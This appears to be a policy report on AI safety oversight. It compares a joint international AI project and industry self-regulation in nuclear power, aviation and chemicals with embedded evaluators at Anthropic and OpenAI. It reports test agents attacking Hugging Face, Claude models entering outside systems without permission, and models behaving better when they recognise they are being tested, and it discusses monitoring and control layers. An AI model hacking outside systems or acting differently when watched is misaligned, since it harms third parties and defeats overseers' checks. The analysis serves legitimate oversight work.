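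A single international project would give spies one target that holds everything worth stealing. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that secrets can be kept with enough effort. They say the Manhattan Project hid its purpose from 1942 to 1946, though it had about 130,000 people at its peak. The project kept the bomb secret from the public, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed the design to the Soviet Union. This is an awkward precedent for a project that recruits from many countries.

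Splitting the encrypted weights among several governments is a better reply, since a thief would have to steal from more than one of them. But the project must put the parts together to run the model, so this mainly protects stored copies. The current arrangement is also vulnerable, because several companies hold comparable secrets and a thief needs to get into only one of them.

Decisions might be slow, as they have been at ITER. Intelsat is the best counterexample. Its members signed an agreement only two years after the American law that started the process, partly because Europe had no satellite technology to bargain with and Comsat had already ordered the first satellite. Forethought acknowledges that allies have more to bargain with in AI, which could prolong the talks. Even two years would be a long time if AI systems are already speeding up AI research.

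Researchers might also have fewer ideas if they all worked in one place. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although this would be somewhat less secure. The network would keep some of the rivalry that CERN has between its two detector teams.

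The hardest objection to answer is that rivals may stay outside the project. If five American companies merged into one project and a strong Chinese developer didn't join, the race would have two competitors instead of six. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that this is safer, but in Polborn's model, two can be the worst number of rivals. Hausenloy and colleagues would deny outsiders chips, while Forethought would also offer them a share of the profits in return for giving up frontier training.

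Intelsat's history is weak evidence that a rival to an international AI project would stay small. The Soviet Union's rival satellite network did stay small, but the Soviets were behind in the technology and made most of their long-distance calls within their own borders. China has capable AI companies and strong reasons to want its own models.

### Could a new project catch up?

EFAI's private partners have promised an average of €160 million a year. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which implies costs of about $21 billion. At that rate, OpenAI spends more in a day than EFAI's private partners have promised per year. Even the €30–35 billion that Pataki and Reddel want for a CERN for AI would cover less than six months of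 OpenAI's costs. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, plans to spend up to $205 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

Computing power for a single model is a smaller obstacle than these sums suggest. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report, puts the laboratory's computing power at 100 million chip-hours a year, or about 11,400 chips running continuously. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they do about 1.4 × 10²⁶ a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train. EFAI could in principle complete one such training run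 a year.

An international project would still need to know how to build a frontier model. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better methods, which companies find through many experiments before the final training run. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help develop their successors, also favors the leading companies because their unreleased models are better than anything a newcomer can buy. A well-funded project could probably reproduce last year's best model, much as DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1 within months, but the leaders would have better models by then.

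A project that starts from scratch is therefore very unlikely to overtake the companies while they continue at full speed. Governments that want a joint project to lead would have to bring the leading companies into it, as Forethought proposes, or stop them, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose. Either option would need the American government's support. EFAI has a better chance in research the companies neglect. According to Le Fil IA, it will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. If one of these replaces today's methods, the leading companies' experience will be worth less.

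## Shared safety oversight in nuclear power, aviation and chemicals

Rival companies give up much less under shared safety oversight than in a joint project, since they keep their own staff, secrets and customers. American nuclear plants, airlines and chemical companies have shared oversight within their own industries for decades, with very different results.

### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

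In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Hardly any radiation reached the public, but the accident hurt the reputation of every company that owned a reactor. Later that year, these companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

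INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Every company with a license to run or build a commercial reactor belongs to INPO, which has 22 members. Members' dues cover most of its annual budget of about $110 million, and members lend it about a third of its technical staff, usually for 18 to 24 months.

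An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. On the larger visits, 18 to 25 experts, some from other companies' plants, review maintenance, training and management and watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. They compare what they see with standards that often go further than the law. INPO grades each plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and reports the grade to the owner's chief executive.

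Chief executives must attend a meeting about these evaluations, according to *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth study of INPO, Joseph Rees called this kind of pressure communitarian regulation. The owners knew each other, agreed on what a well-run plant looked like, and had good reason to fear that another meltdown anywhere would close all their plants.

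Reactor owners also had money at stake. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to help pay. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, argues that the owners grasped this only after Three Mile Island. INPO also sends its evaluations to the industry's mutual insurer, and the results affect each company's premiums. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

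INPO has few penalties of its own. If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. If INPO finds an unreported breach of federal rules, it must make sure the breach is disclosed to the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the agency ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

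A private body could also inspect how plants were managed, which the government was reluctant to do. According to an article from the American Nuclear Society, the NRC had long believed that it should regulate power plants, not people, because it feared that companies would stop feeling responsible for safety if officials told them how to manage. INPO's teams were experienced plant staff, and they could tell an executive that a manager was weak.

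INPO keeps its reports confidential because it thinks plant staff would otherwise stop talking openly, so the public can't check whether a plant deserves its grade. The NRC can see some of the data and, if the company agrees, watch inspections. Congress's auditor, the GAO, reviewed this relationship after two congressmen pointed out that INPO's evaluations could supplement the NRC's own work if the NRC used them properly (GAO, 1991).

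### Fewer emergency shutdowns and more electricity

When something goes wrong in a reactor, the operators or an automatic system can shut the reactor down within seconds. This is called a scram. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident*, used unplanned outages to measure safety because most begin with a scram, which puts extreme stress on equipment and makes a serious accident more likely.

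American reactors had about 530 unplanned shutdowns in 1985, and the number had fallen almost tenfold by 2007, according to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*. Workers' exposure to radiation fell to about a sixth of its 1985 level. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, but that is weak evidence on its own because meltdowns are rare.

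Plants also produced much more electricity. A plant's capacity factor is its output as a percentage of what it would produce at full power all year. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* puts the average for American plants at 48% in 1971 and about 90% in the decade to 2010. INPO now reports a median above 93%, on a slightly different measure that leaves out losses the plant can't control.

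Safety and productivity eventually rose together. The average capacity factor was about 65% in 1978, fell to about 56% in 1980, and took roughly a decade to recover. Stricter rules after the accident helped lengthen the average refueling stop from 8 weeks to more than 14. Most of the gain in output came in the 1990s, when owners learned to do the same work in much less time.

Fewer scrams explain only a small part of that gain. With about 95 reactors in 1985, the 530 shutdowns averaged between five and six per reactor. If each stopped output for two days, a reactor lost about 11 days a year, or 3% of its potential output. Still, a scram is dangerous and expensive, so even an owner who cared only about money had a reason to prevent it.

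It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every American plant belonged to it, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and a lot else changed. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as a natural experiment that brought a sudden and permanent increase in NRC regulation. State authorities also became more likely to stop companies from passing operating costs on to customers. In the late 1990s, many states let plants sell electricity at market prices, which made every extra day of output more valuable to the owner. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade body, NEI, credits several causes together, including a strong regulator.

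Rees nevertheless judged INPO highly successful. Wolak and Taylor, two economists who compared nuclear power with banking, also list it among the reasons the nuclear industry managed risk relatively well. It probably helped, since it gave owners a fast way to learn from each other and a reason to care about other owners' plants.

INPO has also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had built up for years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant. INPO then started special visits to look for this kind of corrosion. Scrams increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows.

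### How airlines learn from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but it had no good way to warn TWA's.

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report such mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and passes on the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, normally waives the penalty even if it learns of the violation some other way. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

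A reporting system relies on people who already know about a problem, rather than on an inspector to find it. These people will speak up only if they trust that they won't lose their jobs for it. Airlines lose little by taking part, because they compete on fares and routes. They also benefit from each other's safety, since a crash at one airline can frighten passengers away from the others.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) uses reports like these, along with accident records and flight data, to decide what to fix. Matthews (2007), in *A Stellar CAST*, traces the team's origins to public alarm over air crashes in the mid-1990s. In August 1996 the White House appointed a commission, which six months later set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions then formed CAST to work out how to meet that goal.

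They divided the work by type of accident. For each type, a joint team of government, union and airline experts analyzed what had gone wrong, and another joint team worked on putting the remedies into practice, according to *Safer Skies*, from the pilots' union ALPA. Airlines adopted the remedies voluntarily. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000) reports that the chosen accident types accounted for more than three quarters of fatal commercial accidents between 1988 and 1997.

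The risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. The original goal used a slightly different measure, fatal accidents per flight hour. The FAA attributes part of the drop to new aircraft and new regulations.

It is hard to divide the credit for safer flying between voluntary cooperation, engineering and regulation. For example, terrain warning systems tell pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and no aircraft with a working one had ever had such an accident, according to AeroSafety World (2009). Voluntary cooperation contributed, since airlines and regulators had studied these accidents together, but engineers had also built better equipment and the FAA had made it compulsory on American airliners.

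CAST then set out to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. *Increase Aviation Safety* (2021), a government progress report, covers five years in which fewer than one person died for every 100 million on board. The official limits for those years were around six deaths per 100 million, so meeting them was easy.

Collecting reports doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners at the airport in a little over three years. The FAA could have moved the helicopter route in response to those records.

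### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's case shows what can happen to safety oversight when a company rushes to answer a rival's product. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, which burned much less fuel than existing aircraft of its size. Designing a new aircraft would have taken Boeing many years, so it put larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967.

The new engines changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to force the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

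Congress had required the FAA to delegate some certification work to manufacturers, Good Morning America reported. Some Boeing employees therefore checked the 737 MAX's design on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes in detail how this went wrong. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it to support a change in the law, but they had some 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews to work from.

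In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2013, Boeing staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the employees who represented the FAA agreed to this plan.

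Boeing approved a more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016. Within hours, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the new version. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who answered said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

The committee attributed much of this to competition with the A320neo. The program's leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one kind of electronics testing to save money. But competition can't be the whole explanation, since Airbus faced it too and the A320neo has had no comparable crashes. Hurrying didn't pay for Boeing, since the FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months and the crisis cost the company more than $20 billion.

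Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," said Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman. The inspectors in this case worked at Boeing every day, so they had better access than INPO's teams, but they lacked independence. A visiting INPO inspector who annoys the manager of a competitor's plant doesn't depend on that manager for a promotion.

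### A chemical industry program without sanctions

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public's opinion of the chemical industry was already falling, and the share with a favorable view fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one company from another. The industry's main trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to join.

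Members accepted ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to reduce pollution but didn't specify by how much. Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox studied the program, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

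King and Lenox could test the program because many chemical companies never joined the association. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. A pound of the most toxic substances, such as arsenic, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant its size in its part of the industry.

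In 1990, companies in the program polluted more than comparable companies outside it. Over the next six years they improved no faster, and in the main analysis more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that membership had no visible effect on emissions.

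The industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half, so a company could truthfully point to great progress since the program began. Non-members started to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. Other explanations are possible; for example, members may have reported their emissions more honestly. The study didn't measure whether members had fewer accidents.

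Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses two problems with a program like this. Companies with bad records gain the most from a respectable label, so they are keen to join. Once they have joined, they can keep the label without doing what the program requires, since nobody checks.

By 2002 the association had replaced the program's codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs need an outside threat to discipline members and impartial checks on whether they comply.

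### What the successful cases had in common

| | Nuclear plants (INPO) | Airlines (reports and CAST) | Boeing 737 MAX | Chemicals (Responsible Care in the 1990s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared blame for accidents** | Strong | Strong | Weak, since passengers could blame Boeing alone | Strong |
| **Access for inspectors** | Regular visits by outsiders | Crews report mistakes and airlines share data | Daily, but the inspectors worked for Boeing | None |
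| **Penalties** | Higher premiums, pressure from other executives, suspension | Waived for most honest reports | The FAA could refuse approval | Expulsion, which nobody had suffered |
| **Regulator in reserve** | The NRC can close a plant | The FAA can make a remedy compulsory | Present, but deferred to Boeing | Regulated pollution but didn't enforce the codes |
| **Speed of technical change** | Slow | Slow | Moderate, with new software on an old design | Slow |

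Shared blame was strong in both nuclear power and chemicals, but only the nuclear companies accepted inspection. So shared blame can get companies to set up a program without making them comply with it. King and Lenox point out that the chemical companies shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect by influencing public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

Penalties seem to matter, but they suit inspections better than reports. INPO needs some way to make a stubborn company act. If NASA passed on pilots' names for punishment, it would soon receive fewer reports. A body that wants both inspection findings and reports would do well to collect them separately.

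A backup regulator helps only if it is willing to act. The FAA had the powers it needed over Boeing, but according to the House committee, its managers had sided with the company against the agency's own technical experts on several safety questions, one of which concerned a different aircraft.

Nuclear power had another advantage not shown in the table. In 1979, most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping each other. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling. Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks* reports that the commission also warned against relying on the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, to set standards. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* found the idea of a drilling institute intriguing but noted that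 oil companies have trade secrets to protect, use more varied methods, and face more trouble from competition law if they cooperate. These obstacles also apply to AI companies.

### Mature industries and fast-moving ones

These were all mature industries, and none of the evidence comes from a technology changing as fast as AI. The NRC licensed no new power reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. The rise in output that accompanied INPO's inspections came from running existing reactors better. This shows that shared oversight can coexist with higher productivity, but it offers almost no evidence about whether oversight can coexist with rapid invention.

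The inspectors' work was possible because the technology changed slowly. INPO's standards draw on decades of experience with similar reactors, and a plant that passes an inspection is still much the same two years later. An AI company releases several models in that time, so an inspector who came every two years would not see most of them before release. CAST could use crashes from 1988 to make flights safer in 2005 because the aircraft, and the ways they crashed, were still similar. Last year's AI failures may not include the worst that next year's models could cause.

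INPO has partly moved away from fixed visits. Since 2014 it has also monitored data from every plant continuously, and plant managers now receive a summary twice a quarter. Members can compare their reactors with the rest of the industry on a shared digital platform, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). Continuous monitoring would be fast enough for AI, but it relies on measures that everyone accepts as signs of danger, such as scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns) and radiation doses. AI has few such measures. Confidential incident reporting should be easier to copy, because an engineer can report that a model did something alarming before anyone has agreed on how to measure it.

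Fast change also makes independent inspectors harder to find. When a technology has hardly changed in 20 years, thousands of people outside any one company understand it well enough to inspect it. The people who best understand a new AI model work for the company that built it, and letting them certify it would repeat the arrangement at Boeing. Embedding evaluators in AI companies is meant to give outsiders the same knowledge, but the evaluators have to learn about each model quickly enough to object before the company moves on to the next.

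## Outside evaluators and common safety commitments at AI companies

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, when a swarm of them attacked outside systems. The attack later alarmed Amodei. One target was Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models.

Other companies also had reason to treat the attack as their problem. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own, according to Mascellino. AI companies also share the blame for each other's accidents, much as reactor owners did after Three Mile Island, because a legislator who wants to ban dangerous AI after such an attack is unlikely to exempt companies whose agents behaved well.

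Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. The evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only its developer's staff are using it. Its safety also depends on how the company operates, including whether monitors cover everything the agents do. A model may also behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested.

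Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. An outsider who was free to talk to staff might have heard those warnings.

### What METR can see and publish at Anthropic

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Altman also promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic's first embedded team comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

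In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see this material and publish their conclusions. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, published in November, shows how this works:

1. METR asks for data, documents and interviews. Anthropic can refuse individual requests.
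2. METR chooses its own methods and reaches its own conclusions.
3. Anthropic reads the draft and can remove any information that isn't already public.
4. METR publishes the report. It may disclose that Anthropic removed something, and whether its findings depended on it.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over publication. Anthropic didn't pay METR for the assessment, but it gave METR free use of its models, mostly to analyze data.

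Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with more organizations, including Hugging Face.

### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

In the November assessment, METR examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and so how close the company is to recursive self-improvement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

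METR's main measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many standard tests. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on this index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8.

That margin covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 with other assumptions about how hard the tests are, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. That could mean the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other companies do.

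After weighing this and other evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, and METR was unsure how well it applies to less clearly defined work.

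METR also estimated that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause it. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave this little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still wait just as long for the training run.

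The assessment also showed what access can add to a company's own reports. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, the company's best estimate was just below two, but it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. The public wording was defensible, but few readers would have guessed how close the number was to two. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

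In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Evidence that could help a rival

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check it. The redacted evidence included estimates of how fast training methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

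Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive. This explanation is believable, because rivals could copy methods they learned were working, so a full report might have sped up the race it was meant to expose.

Rivalry limits oversight even when the inspector has good access. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of METR's main conclusions was that it saw no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further. Anyone planning for recursive self-improvement would want to examine that claim, but the details are redacted. Outsiders also can't tell whether a particular redaction protects a research method or the company's reputation.

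One remedy would be to send the full report to a body that doesn't compete with Anthropic, such as a government agency. That agency would need staff who can understand the report and keep it secret.

Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Without that figure, outsiders can't verify a promise to devote more computing power to safety, and rivals have little reason to match it.

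### How OpenAI's four agreements differ

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Each agreement has its own subject and limits.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
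| Goodfire | Models' inner workings during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers; some publication |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and possibly its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; no publication about models used only inside OpenAI |

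These terms are narrower than what Altman promised. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. That rule would make it harder for staff to pass on warnings that their managers had ignored.

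Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Transluce may not publish results about internal models, which is a serious limit because agents can cause trouble long before release, as the Hugging Face attack showed. But it can report which of its requests OpenAI refused. Its full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes to that committee too. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable.

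OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired, thinks the company is quietly retreating from Altman's promise. He had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such delays are common in computer security, where early publication can help attackers. But with a delay of a few months, the public could learn about a model's faults only after its successor is in use.

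### The White House Accord

The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 is formally called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for OpenAI. Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed for their companies. According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

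1. Staff monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. This covers help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and attempts by a model to enter systems it shouldn't.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
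4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The layers guard against different failures. Engineers may miss a fault, the internal team may be too close to the engineers to object, and executives may ignore both. At OpenAI, where executives reportedly dismissed warnings, direct reporting to the board might have helped. But a board is also responsible for the company's commercial success, and no later layer checks its decisions.

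President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. It does not rule out later laws, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord's third layer is too loose to stop a company from gaining an advantage by doing less than the others. Anthropic cites the accord in announcing METR's broad access, while OpenAI cites it for its much narrower agreements.

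### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop common methods, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities in frontier AI.

The Frontier Model Forum also publishes what its members have learned about testing. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three ways to find out whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon. The least demanding is to compare its scores on biology tests with those of an older model its developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores higher, the developer can test for a specific skill that experts think amateurs lack, such as carrying out laboratory procedures. The most demanding method is a simulation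 in which novices attempt a harmless version of the whole task, some with the model and some without, to see how much the model helps.

Companies can share methods like these without revealing much about how to build a better model. But the Frontier Model Forum lets each developer choose its own methods, as long as they rigorously connect the evidence to the conclusion. Two members could therefore test similar models in different ways, set different thresholds for danger and reach opposite decisions about release. INPO, by contrast, grades every American nuclear plant on the same scale.

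### State laws and their penalties

Three American states have gone further and passed laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. The law makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company writes them and can weaken them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its core pledge in February.

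New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that these companies will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million, about what OpenAI takes in every 13 minutes at its third-quarter revenue.

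Illinois' SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, when AI companies may already have replaced today's models several times.

California's law also has gaps. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, so OpenAI might have had to report it only if it fit another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The law also defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, so a definition based on computing power may miss some frontier models.

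### Do evaluators need penalties behind them?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank supervisors. He objects that banks have supervisors because the government requires them, and that such monitoring fails without the threat of heavy fines. He expects evaluators at AI companies to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved misleading accounts at the energy company Enron.

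Karpf's argument is partly about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic's success. If they earn a fifth of that for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, they will eventually apply for jobs there. METR's November assessment suggests that this worry is realistic. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

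In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found that Anthropic's own evidence did not adequately support it. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR expected the company to revise its report in response. An evaluator can therefore put public pressure on a company to correct its work, even without the power to fine it.

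The Enron comparison is also weaker than it looks. American law already required companies like Enron to have their accounts audited, but Enron's auditor, Andersen, still failed. Andersen earned more from Enron for consulting than for auditing, whereas METR took no payment from Anthropic. An inspector needs independence as well as legal backing, and a voluntary scheme can provide some independence.

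Publicity works only on a company that cares about its reputation and lets the evaluator in. Anthropic could drop the check on its computing power without penalty, whereas a bank could hardly refuse its supervisor. Karpf is therefore right that voluntary access isn't enough for the companies that most need inspection. Amodei also wants outside evaluation to be mandatory, so they disagree less about penalties than about who should write the rules. Karpf doesn't trust AI companies to shape them, and points to former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's view that the commission could already enforce the law more aggressively.

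### Effects on speed and safety so far
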